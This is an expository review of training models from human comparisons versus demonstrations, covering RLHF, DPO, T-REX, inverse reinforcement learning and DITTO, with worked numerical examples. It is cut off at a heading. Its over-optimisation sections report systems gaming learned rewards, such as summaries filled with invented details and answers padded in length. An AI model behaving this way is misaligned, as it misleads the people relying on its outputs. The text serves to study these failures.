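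The robot began with an untrained controller. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare them. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices, which scored each moment of a clip and added up the scores. As the controller learned to earn higher scores, the robot's new attempts became new clips for the person to judge. To save the person's time, the researchers trained several reward models and mostly asked about pairs for which the models' predictions differed. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is easy.

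After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a robot called Hopper could flip backwards, land upright and do it again. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg.

The backflip became the best-known illustration of learning from comparisons, but it is rather thin evidence. The researchers did the judging themselves, presented the result as a video, and did not try to teach the same trick from demonstrations. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) repeated the method with 350 labels. The goal was as many backflips as possible in eight seconds, and the robot managed one. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), 300 comparisons were enough for repeated double backflips, but only with a reward model that could take earlier moments into account. A reward model that scored each moment in isolation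 failed because it could not count rotations, even if the judge could recognize a double backflip on sight.

Christiano and colleagues' more careful tests used tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the learning system. On eight simulated robotics tasks, about 700 human comparisons per task brought performance close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. Seven Atari games were harder, and 5,500 human comparisons per game gave mixed results. In the racing game Enduro, learning from human judgements worked better than learning from the score with a similar algorithm. An untrained system almost never overtakes another car by chance, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from, whereas the judges tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

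### Summaries that readers preferred to the originals

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to a task where demonstrations were plentiful. Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary, and the researchers collected 123,169 posts with such summaries. They trained language models on these with SFT and then used RLHF. Their released dataset contains 64,832 comparisons between summaries.

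To measure the result, they asked people to choose between a model's summary and the one written by the post's author. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons 61% of the time, but those of an SFT model ten times as large only 43% of the time. The larger model trained on comparisons, with 6.7 billion parameters, did better still. Its summaries tended to be longer than the SFT model's, and length accounted for about a third of its advantage, but people still preferred them to the human-written summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length. On a separate seven-point scale, 45% of its summaries received the top mark for overall quality, compared with 23% of the human-written summaries and 20% of those from the SFT model of the same size.

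In one of the posts, a nervous 20-year-old asks for advice about his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach. His own summary describes a first date after three years in a relationship and says that he is terrified. The model trained on comparisons wrote that he was going on his first ever date, cycling to the beach, and was a bit nervous and excited, which is closer to the post.

So the model did outperform its demonstrators, but they were anonymous posters summarising their own troubles for free. The comparisons came from paid annotators with detailed instructions, regular feedback and thousands of hours for the work. The experiment therefore changed the people and the standard of quality as well as the form of the data. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, which was the obvious control. Without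 it, nobody knows how much of the gap careful writers might have closed.

The researchers also had the Reddit-trained models summarise news articles. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on summaries of news articles, although its summaries were only about half as long. The Reddit-trained SFT models did much worse. This result is harder to attribute to careless Reddit posters. The model trained on comparisons seems to have learned something about good summaries in general, or at least something less tied to Reddit than what the SFT models learned from demonstrations.

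### InstructGPT and Llama 2

Summarising is a narrow task, but with InstructGPT, OpenAI tried the same method on whatever its customers asked for, from brainstorming to chat. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three sets of prompts. About 13,000 came with demonstrations, 33,000 came with rankings of several answers, and 31,000 had no human labels and were used only for reinforcement learning.

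Ranking gave the team more comparisons from each reading. An annotator who ranks four answers has implicitly made six comparisons, and one who ranks nine has made 36. Each answer appears in several of these comparisons, so the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them all together. Treating each prompt's comparisons as a single training example solved the problem.

The team trained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Across these sizes, annotators liked the original GPT-3 least, followed by GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, the SFT models and then the RLHF models, which they liked most. At the largest size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers to the SFT model's about 73% of the time and to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training the largest model with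 RLHF took about twelve times as much computation as SFT, but less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

The 73% figure comes from a direct comparison of SFT and RLHF models of the same size, but the RLHF models had more training data because they learned from the demonstrations first and then from the rankings as well. The team could partly rule out the worry that the models had merely learned the tastes of the people who graded them, since annotators who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

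*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot that Meta trained first with SFT and then with repeated rounds of RLHF. The team moved its annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them after finding that the SFT model's answers were often as good as those the annotators wrote by hand, which meant that paying for more handwritten answers would add little. Touvron and colleagues also argue that a model that imitates annotators learns from their worst writing as well as their best, and that the skill of the best writers limits how good it can become. Their judgement carries some weight because they had tried both methods, but they did not test it by spending equal sums on each.

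### Ranking bad demonstrations

If a ranking is the only thing added to a fixed set of demonstrations, any gain can't be due to better demonstrators. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tested this setup with a method called T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*.

For each of eight Atari games, the researchers recorded 12 full playthroughs by software players at different stages of training, most of them poor. They ranked the recordings by score. Then they trained a reward model on pairs of clips, with the score and number of lives hidden, so that the clip from the higher-ranked recording would usually receive the higher total reward. They used this learned reward to train a new player. For comparison, they also trained another player to imitate the same recordings.

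| Game | Best recording | Imitation | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best recording in seven games. The "best recording" column is a fairer comparison than the imitator, which was weak because it was given only the screen images and had to infer the player's button presses. The ranking helps because it shows which features go with better play. If longer survival and more broken bricks both go with a higher rank, an agent can learn to survive longer and break more bricks than the player did in any recording.

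Such extrapolation is risky. The T-REX player scored zero in Hero. In Q\*bert, it got a huge score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of the recordings. The learned reward was a poor guide to the real score in that game. In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favored long games over winning ones.

The rankings in the table are also perfect, since they come from the true scores. When crowd workers ranked the same recordings by eye, they put between 63% and 88% of pairs in the right order, and T-REX outperformed the recorded player in five games instead of seven. When trained on recordings of human novices, ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best novice in three out of five games.

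### Weak answers and weaker ones

The closest equivalent for language models is an experiment with deliberately mediocre text. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even when it could write a better answer than either. Training the model to imitate the better of the two should then make it worse, while preference optimisation on the pair should improve it.

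The first experiment measured the number of bold section headings per answer. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, used an average of 5.9. After SFT on answers with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat an answer with two, it rose to 81.1, with the model turning almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference brought the average down to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. Since the answers with three headings were the same throughout, the rise must have come from the contrast between the paired answers.

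Imitation can also overshoot. After SFT on answers with nine headings, the model averaged 24.6 headings per answer, well beyond anything in the data, so the demonstrations do not set an exact ceiling in practice.

Next the researchers took a public preference dataset and removed every answer written by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. They trained two Llama models on the rest, either by SFT on the preferred answers or by DPO on the pairs. The table gives average scores on eight standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and similar abilities.

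| | Before | SFT on the preferred answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The gains are small, but SFT on the very same preferred answers did considerable damage.

In a larger trial, Geng and colleagues started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters. The original recipe for its preference data used strong models to write answers and GPT-4o to judge them, and the judging cost roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used a model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 3B, to write every preferred answer and one with 1.5 billion to write every rejected answer, without a judge. Training on these pairs raised the average score on eleven tests from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original preference data.

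Qwen 2.5 3B, the "weak" model, scored about the same on average as Tülu, the model it helped to train, but it scored 63.1 on a hard mathematics test where Tülu scored 31.2. Tülu's improvement to 42.6 may have come partly from learning from a model that was better at mathematics. Qwen 2.5 1.5B gives clearer evidence that a weaker model can help, because it scored 66.2% on school mathematics problems when Tülu scored 76.0%. Training on pairs in which the 1.5B model's answers were preferred to those of an even smaller model raised Tülu's score to 79.8%.

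How can two bad teachers improve a good student? Geng and colleagues prove a version of the result for a simple classifier that sorts points into two groups. Each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Write $\alpha$ for the cosine of this angle. A student with $\alpha_0 = 0.8$ is right about 80% of the time, and teachers with $\alpha_c = 0.3$ and $\alpha_r = 0.1$ are right about 60% and 53% of the time. Training pushes the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, so the student moves along the difference between them. However bad both teachers are, that difference points partly in the correct direction, because $\alpha_c$ is greater than $\alpha_r$. The useful part of the push is

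$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) = 0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$$

The teachers' errors may, however, reinforce the student's own, which would cancel some of the useful push. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so unrelated errors usually overlap very little. In this example, with a thousand dimensions and errors in independent random directions, the overlap would typically cancel less than a third of the useful push. The formula also shows why the gains shrink as the student improves, since the useful part is only about 0.02 at $\alpha_0 = 0.95$.

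The proof assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, but language models that learned from much the same web pages probably share many misconceptions. So the proof explains how learning from weak pairs can work, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The main experiment also provides little evidence about human judgement, because the preference labels simply assumed that the larger model's response was better in each pair. GPT-4o agreed with this assumption on 80.5% of the pairs, and using its labels instead gave a similar result. The experiment supports the value of contrast between responses, regardless of whether a person supplies it.

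### Correcting the model's own mistakes

A model that learns only from demonstrations gets no training on how to continue after its own errors. In training, it predicts each token from text that a competent person wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own output. Suppose it has a 1% chance at each token of drifting into text unlike anything in the demonstrations. Its chance of writing 200 tokens without drifting is then only 13%, and the demonstrations don't show how to recover. Stiennon and colleagues give this as one reason imitation falls short, and they expect comparisons to help most with long outputs.

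Comparisons can cover these situations because people judge what the model actually wrote. But people have to keep comparing new outputs as the model changes. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, using artificial judgements derived from the true score. In Pong, the reward model sometimes learned that losing a point is bad but not that winning one is good. The player became very good at returning the ball but didn't try to score, so the rallies went on and on. Early clips couldn't have shown this behaviour because the early players weren't good enough to do it. Touvron and colleagues kept collecting comparisons as Llama 2-Chat improved, because their reward models would otherwise have had to score answers unlike any they had learned from.

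This advantage comes more from fresh data than from comparisons themselves. An annotator could rewrite one of the model's flawed answers, producing a demonstration that addresses a real mistake. Stiennon and colleagues list such edits among the kinds of feedback worth exploring. Comparisons can also be useful without the model's own outputs, since Tülu improved by learning from pairs that two other models had written.

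### Where the gains stop

When a model learns from comparisons, it is limited by how well people can judge the task rather than how well they can demonstrate it. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments with Q\*bert, a player trained on artificial judgements based on the true score eventually became almost as good as one trained on the score itself. With human judges, the player never learned to get past the first level. The method and the game were the same, so the most likely cause is that people couldn't tell which clip was better. The researchers suspect that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to evaluate.

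Training on correct preferences can still make a model worse. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models of different sizes and found that a bigger gap in quality generally gave a better result, but gaps beyond about half a point on a five-point scale brought no further gain. In two of the datasets, the largest model's answers were preferred to those of the models closest to it in size, and training Tülu on these pairs made it worse. DPO had lowered the probability of both answers in each pair. Since both were much better than what Tülu usually wrote, the researchers think Tülu may have been unlearning good behaviour.

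The reward model is only an estimate of what people prefer, so optimising too hard against it can make outputs worse, a problem called reward over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an early reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for straying from the starting model, and asked people to judge the summaries. At first the summaries improved. With further optimisation, the predicted scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less and less, and eventually higher predicted scores went with lower human preference.

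The formula for the optimum of RLHF shows how it can happen. Suppose a summariser produces an ordinary summary 79.9% of the time, a good one 20% of the time and, once in a thousand times, a slick summary full of invented details. Their true values are 0, 1 and −2. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the slick summary a 2, because the annotators never saw one like it. Reducing the penalty $\beta$ then has the following effect:

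| | Good summaries | Slick summaries | Average predicted score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 20% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| β = 1 | 40% | 0.5% | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| β = 0.5 | 63% | 2.3% | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| β = 0.25 | 74% | 20% | 1.15 | 0.34 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.9% | 99% | 1.99 | −1.97 |

The predicted score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only that column would keep training. The reward model is the same in every row. An error that affected one summary in a thousand did almost no harm until training began to favor the summaries it affected.

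Some of these errors are easy to find. When Stiennon and colleagues' annotators improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The model had learned a general bias toward longer summaries. Accuracy improves slowly with more data. Doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by 1.8.

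A stronger penalty limits both the damage and the improvement, and it doesn't prevent every side effect. InstructGPT's scores on several standard language tests fell during RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues found that increasing the penalty never fully restored its scores on two reading-comprehension tests and considerably reduced the reward. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the training worked better.

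DPO doesn't fit a separate reward model, but it can still push a model too far in the direction its comparisons favour. In the headings experiment, each pair reflected a mild preference for three headings over two, but the trained model produced 81 headings.

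## The case that demonstrations already reveal what people prefer

Most of the faults that advocates of comparisons find in demonstrations come from SFT, which only copies the examples. A demonstration is evidence of a preference. If a model drafts a condolence letter and the user deletes it and writes another, the user evidently preferred their own letter. A developer can treat this as a comparison that the user's letter won, without asking anyone to judge. On this view, a better method than SFT could learn more from the same examples.

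### From behaviour back to a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour of someone competent and searches for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a given reward. Suppose a driver slows down near every school. Copying the driver's pedal movements works on those streets, but someone who infers that the driver wants to protect children can also guess what the driver would do near a playground.

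More than one reward always fits the demonstrations. A reward of zero for everything, for example, fits whatever the driver does, because it makes all behaviour equally good. A common remedy is to compare the demonstrations with the learner's own attempts, then raise the reward for behaviour that is more common in the demonstrations and lower it for behaviour that is more common in the attempts. The learner trains on the new reward and makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats until its attempts are hard to tell apart from the demonstrations.

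For a language model, one can also run the formula for the optimum of RLHF backwards. If the demonstrators behave like the ideal model for some reward, that reward must be, up to a constant for each prompt,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $q$ is again the demonstrators' mix of answers and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is now the model before it has seen any demonstrations. Take the three answers A, B and C from the earlier example, and infer the reward with $\beta = 1$:

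| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Demonstrators | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Inferred reward | 0.92 | 0 | −1.39 |
| After training on that reward, β = 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| After training on that reward, β = 0.5 | 75% | 24% | 1.5% |

With $\beta = 1$, the model reproduces the demonstrators' mix, as SFT would have. Any benefit has to come from using the reward differently, such as by weakening the penalty. At $\beta = 0.5$, the model gives A more often than the demonstrators do, and whether that is an improvement depends on why they favoured A.

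### What SFT minimises

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. SFT minimises the forward divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$, which is very large if the model almost never does something that demonstrators often do. The reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$, is very large if the model often does something that demonstrators almost never do. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) shows that matching the demonstrators' whole answers under the forward divergence gives the same objective as matching them token by token.

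The order matters only when the model can't match the demonstrators exactly. Suppose that demonstrators answer requests for a birthday message with a joke or a sincere note, and very occasionally with an awkward mixture. A limited model might have to choose between spreading its answers out and specialising:

| | Joke | Sincere note | Awkward mixture | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
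| Demonstrators | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
| Spreading out | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Specialising | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

SFT would favour the model with more varied messages, even though a third of them are awkward. Minimising the reverse divergence would favour the specialist, which writes well but almost never sincerely. Sun concludes that SFT suits tasks with a narrow range of right answers, and that other objectives suit open-ended tasks, especially when there are few demonstrations. Sun's notes are preliminary and include no experiments.

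Nobody can compute the reverse divergence directly, because it requires the demonstrators' probability of writing an answer that the model wrote. The usual solution is to train a second model, called a discriminator, to tell demonstrations from the model's samples. If it sees equal numbers of each, the best possible discriminator gives an answer this probability of being a demonstration:

$$D(x,y) = \frac{q(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)+\pi(y\mid x)}, \qquad \log\frac{D}{1-D} = \log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

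For answer A, $D$ is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 71%, and the log odds are 0.92, the same as the reward in the first table. A classifier that recognises demonstrations can therefore, in principle, serve as a reward model.

### A reward model without comparisons

Sun and van der Schaar (2024) turned this idea into a method called Alignment from Demonstrations in *Inverse-RLignment*. They object to preference data for four reasons. The labels are noisy, because both answers usually come from the same model and may be about equally good. Developers ideally keep collecting comparisons throughout training, which is expensive. Fitting a reward model requires an assumption such as Bradley–Terry. Annotators or a commercial model also have to see the data, which may be impossible with private records.

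On the third complaint, Sun points out that Bradley–Terry scores work for chess because a limited number of players play many games. In preference data, nearly every answer is new and appears in very few comparisons. Some prompts are also much harder to judge than others, so scoring them all on a single scale is rather like using one rating system for chess, Go and poker.

These are reasonable complaints, but Sun and van der Schaar go too far when they claim that demonstrations are always higher in quality and less noisy. The failed first version of the PALMS dataset and the uneven writing Meta's team found among annotators for Llama 2 are counterexamples. The privacy argument is strongest where demonstrations already exist, as with a hospital's past diagnoses.

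Sun and van der Schaar ran SFT first, then trained the discriminator to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the initial model's. If GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, a discriminator trained to tell them from the initial model's answers can succeed by recognising GPT-4's usual verbs and formatting, which have little to do with quality. Since the fine-tuned model started as the initial model, the differences between their answers should mostly come from the demonstrations. Training on the contrast between two weak models improved Tülu in a similar way.

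They tested the method with GPT-2 on harmlessness and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on helpfulness, using tens of thousands of demonstrations from GPT-4. The fine-tuned model wrote several answers to each prompt and the reward model picked one, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. GPT-4 then judged the chosen answers:

| Answers picked by the demonstration-based reward | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
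|---|---|---|
| Against the SFT model | 68% wins, 18% losses | 93% wins, 3% losses |
| Against answers picked by a reward model fitted to human comparisons | 42% wins, 23% losses | 32% wins, 38% losses |

So the demonstrations contained information that SFT had not used, and the reward inferred from them was about as useful as one from human comparisons. But GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so some of the wins may reflect a bias toward its own style. OpenAI's content filter also blocked about 40% of the harmlessness prompts, probably including many of the worst.

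Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, inferred a reward from 4,000 demonstrations and used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They restricted the discriminator to eight features of an answer, including its length, its topics and another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, so that people could inspect the reward. Excluding ties, a judge preferred the SFT model to the original 79.0% of the time, and further training on the inferred reward raised this to 85.8%.

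The gain depended on retraining the discriminator as the model changed. With a frozen discriminator, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532, and the win rate fell to 58.1%. The discriminator had learned to associate length with demonstrations, so training against it made the model's answers longer. A reward inferred from demonstrations can therefore be over-optimised, just like one fitted to comparisons.

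Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, and a single language model judged the results. The helpfulness and harmlessness ratings also added outside information about what people want. With a Gemma model, simply maximising those two ratings after SFT gave a 75.9% win rate, compared with 61.8% for the inferred reward.

### Seven examples from one writer

Treating a demonstration as the winner is safest when the goal is to write like the demonstrator, because a person's own emails are bound to be in that person's style. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, designed a method called DITTO for this case. It starts with a short round of SFT on a handful of texts by one person. The model then writes several answers to the same prompts, and DITTO counts the person's text as better than all of them. DPO on these pairs produces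 an improved model, which writes new losing answers for the next round. DITTO also assumes that each version of the model beats the one before:

$$\text{demonstrations} \succ \text{latest model} \succ \text{earlier versions} \succ \text{first version}$$

In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with a sample from the latest model, 20% compare a demonstration with a sample from an earlier version, and 10% compare samples from two different versions. With ten samples per demonstration, seven demonstrations supply 70 new comparisons a round without anyone having to judge them.

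Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on seven texts from each of 20 authors and had GPT-4 judge which of two outputs was closer to the author's real writing. Averaged over comparisons with all the other methods, DITTO won 72% of the time on emails and blog posts, while SFT won 57%. On news articles, DITTO won 83% and SFT won 74%. SFT's win rate on emails and blog posts varied widely, from 18% for one author to 86% for another.

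They also ran a study with 16 people, who each supplied four emails and later chose between outputs without knowing their source. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons and SFT won 55.5%. GPT-4 won 51.6% when its prompt included the same emails, and 46.9% with a prompt that the participants had refined themselves. Participants could write their demonstrations by editing GPT-4's drafts, and they often changed nearly half the text, so those demonstrations were judgements against a model's answer.

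Fresh samples also mattered for DITTO, whose win rate fell from 70% to 57% when the researchers generated all the losing answers at the start. Shaikh and colleagues also report that a person needs about a tenth as many demonstrations as pairwise judgements for the same benefit. But writing an email takes much longer than choosing between two, so the saving in time must be smaller.

### When the detour should make no difference

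A reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond what was in its training data, and it may lose some of that. Sampling from the language model adds none either. It is therefore unclear why inferring a reward first should work better than training directly on the data.

Under ideal conditions it doesn't, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). They show that RLHF and direct training on the same comparisons reach the same optimum, however many comparisons there are, if three conditions hold:

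- The reward model and the language model are equally expressive, so that every reward function available to one corresponds to a language model available to the other.
- Training finds the exact optimum at every stage.
- If there is a penalty for straying from a reference model, the ideal language model is one that the network can represent.

They also prove a result about turning demonstrations into comparisons. SPIN, a method that resembles DITTO but uses much larger datasets, pairs each demonstration with a sample from the current model. In a version with a linear loss, this is exactly the same as SFT on average. Raising the probability of the demonstration is just what SFT does, and the average effect of pushing down the model's own samples is proportional to

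$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. The proof doesn't cover DITTO, which uses DPO's logistic loss and samples from older versions of the model. But it does show that relabelling demonstrations as winners is not enough by itself. In Shaikh and colleagues' tests, SPIN actually did worse than SFT on both sets of authors.

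### Why it helps anyway

In practice, fitting a reward model first usually does help, and Swamy and colleagues tried to find out why. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same starting model, human comparisons and DPO settings throughout. The first version ran DPO directly on the human comparisons. In the second, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model fitted to those same comparisons ranked the summaries, and DPO used the best and worst. The second version's summaries did better when GPT-4o judged them. The second method even improved a model already trained with the first, with no new human data.

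The two versions took the same number of training steps and used the same kind of penalty, so neither is likely to explain the difference between them. Nearly tripling the number of training pairs by adding prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that fresh samples simply make the optimum easier to find.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that checking can be simpler to learn than generating. A model that judges routes through a maze only has to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a model that produces routes has to learn which way to turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, so a reward model may quickly learn a simple rule. Reinforcement learning then only has to search through behaviour that is optimal under some simple rule, whereas direct training searches through all possible behaviour.

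A reward model much smaller than the summariser picked summaries almost as well as a full-sized one, and a larger one brought no clear improvement. This suggests that the function for judging these summaries is fairly simple. The classical argument for inverse reinforcement learning rests on the same reasoning, that a simple goal may explain complicated behaviour. This reasoning concerns what a network can learn from limited data, not whether people find judging easier than writing.

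Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against its rivals, and these experiments cover a single task. If the explanation is right, a reward model should help little when judging a piece of writing well is as complicated as writing it well, which may be the case when the goal is to match one person's sense of humour.

### Habits that look like preferences

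A supporter of comparisons can accept all this and still object that the inferred reward also reflects the demonstrators' prejudices and blind spots. People write what occurs to them, so a demonstration is weak evidence that its author would prefer it to a better answer they didn't think of. If every demonstrator makes the same mistake, a discriminator may treat it as a sign of a good answer. Sun and van der Schaar themselves warn that demonstrations reflect the prejudices of their sources.

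Inferring a reward can make such a bias worse. Suppose a model refers to an unnamed nurse as "she" 60% of the time and the demonstrators do so 80% of the time. SFT would bring the model to 80%. Inferring a reward with $\beta = 1$ and then training on it with the penalty reduced to $\beta = 0.5$ would bring it to 91%. This is the same calculation that made answer A more common, and nothing in the demonstrations distinguishes a habit from a preference.

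Demonstrations also provide little direct evidence about how people would rank two of the model's own answers. Wiliński and colleagues found that their discriminators scored a demonstration above a model's answer 83% of the time for adult users and 91% for children. But when the discriminators picked the best of 16 model answers, a judge preferred that answer to a random one only 58% of the time, excluding ties. The researchers suspect that the 16 answers were too similar for the choice to matter much.

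Whether an inferred reward can take a model past its demonstrators is disputed. Shaikh and colleagues give a condition under which DITTO would do so. Let $r$ be the person's true reward, $\hat\pi$ the trained model, $\pi^*$ the ideal model and $J(\pi^*)$ its average reward minus the penalty for straying. The trained model beats the demonstrations if

$$J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[r] > \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

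Roughly, a model can outperform its demonstrator only if the demonstrations leave more room for improvement than the model loses through its own errors. But DITTO assumes that the demonstrator already earns the highest possible average reward, in which case no model can do better on average. If that assumption is wrong, some of the model's answers may be better than the demonstrations, but DITTO will still rank them lower. T-REX did outperform the players it learned from, but it also used a ranking of their recordings, which demonstrations alone don't supply.

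## Is judging easier than showing?

"Judging is easier than showing" could mean that people can judge work they could not produce, that they judge work faster than they produce it, or that they judge it more consistently. Any one of these claims can be true without the others. Lambert calls the idea a core intuition behind preference data, but the evidence for it is patchier than its popularity suggests.

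### Why good demonstrations are hard to make

The main argument for comparisons was that people can judge work they couldn't produce. In *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values*, a survey of what developers align models to, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) say that labour costs always limit the number of demonstrations, and that people struggle to produce expert examples for some tasks.

Demonstrators can choose existing examples instead of making their own. Three-quarters of LIMA's thousand answers, for instance, came from websites. Choosing examples is a kind of judging, and someone who can't paint can still choose a fine portrait from a museum's collection. The difficulty of making examples is therefore a drawback of demonstrations mainly where there are no good existing ones to choose from.

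A second difficulty is that beauty has no single right answer. Good portraits of the same sitter may have little in common, and SFT rewards the model only for making the chosen one more probable. Training therefore takes many examples to separate the features that matter from those that don't. PALMS avoided this problem by having its writer describe several views of beauty, which teaches a model to discuss beauty but does little to help it make anything beautiful.

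The standard is also often tacit. People know a tactful refusal when they read one, but they may not be able to explain what makes it tactful, so a developer can't properly brief someone to write one. A judge can choose between responses without giving a reason, but then nobody knows which quality the judge was responding to. Yao and colleagues count this lack of explicit criteria as a weakness of comparisons.

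Good conduct is also hard to demonstrate in rare cases. Suppose a carer asks an assistant whether to keep telling a patient with dementia that her dead husband is on his way home. Sensible people disagree about this, and there may be no collection of excellent replies to copy from. Someone writing a demonstration has to invent a reply that is both kind and honest, while a judge only has to choose between two drafts.

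Fairness is different because it is often a property of many outputs together. A thousand stories in which every surgeon is a man can be unfair even if no single story is. A set of demonstrations can teach the right balance, since SFT at its optimum reproduces the proportions in its data. Ordinary comparisons do worse, because a judge who sees one story about a man and one about a woman has no good reason to prefer either. If judges always chose the woman, a model with a weak penalty would end up writing almost entirely about women. To judge balance, they would have to compare whole batches of stories, as they would with images.

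### Thurstone's scale

Psychologists have studied comparisons for about a century, and some of their first material was schoolwork. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. He noticed that people are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days may prefer a different one each time.

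Thurstone used this inconsistency as a ruler. He supposed that each sample makes an impression of quality that varies around a usual value, and that people choose whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. The closer the two usual values are, the more often the choice will flip. His law is

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the positions of the two samples on the scale, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how much the impressions of each sample vary, and $r$ is the correlation between those impressions. $x_{12}$ is the share of judgements that favour the first sample, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve.

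In the simplest version, both impressions vary by one unit and $r$ is zero, so the square root is 1.41. If 76% of judgements favour A over B, $x_{12}$ is 0.71 and A is one unit ahead. If B leads C by the same margin, A should be two units ahead of C and win 92% of the time. If A wins only 60%, a single scale doesn't fit these samples. Thurstone later called the law's unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but valued the consistency checks it allows. Replacing the normal curve with a logistic one gives the Bradley–Terry model, so reward models are closely related to a method for grading handwriting.

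One reason comparing might be less noisy than scoring is the correlation $r$. An observer in a generous mood overrates both samples, and the shared part of the error cancels. With $r = 0.5$, the difference between the two impressions varies by 1 unit instead of 1.41. This error does not cancel between marks given on different days. Thurstone expected little benefit with complicated material, because a very fine sample also makes its neighbour look slightly worse, which lowers $r$. For handwriting, he thought it safe to set $r$ to zero.

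Thurstone's law describes one person who judges each pair many times, whereas alignment datasets usually contain one or a few judgements per pair, from different people. He thought the law could also apply to a group, provided the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the samples. That seems a strong assumption for judgements of beauty or good conduct.

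### Why scores are hard to give

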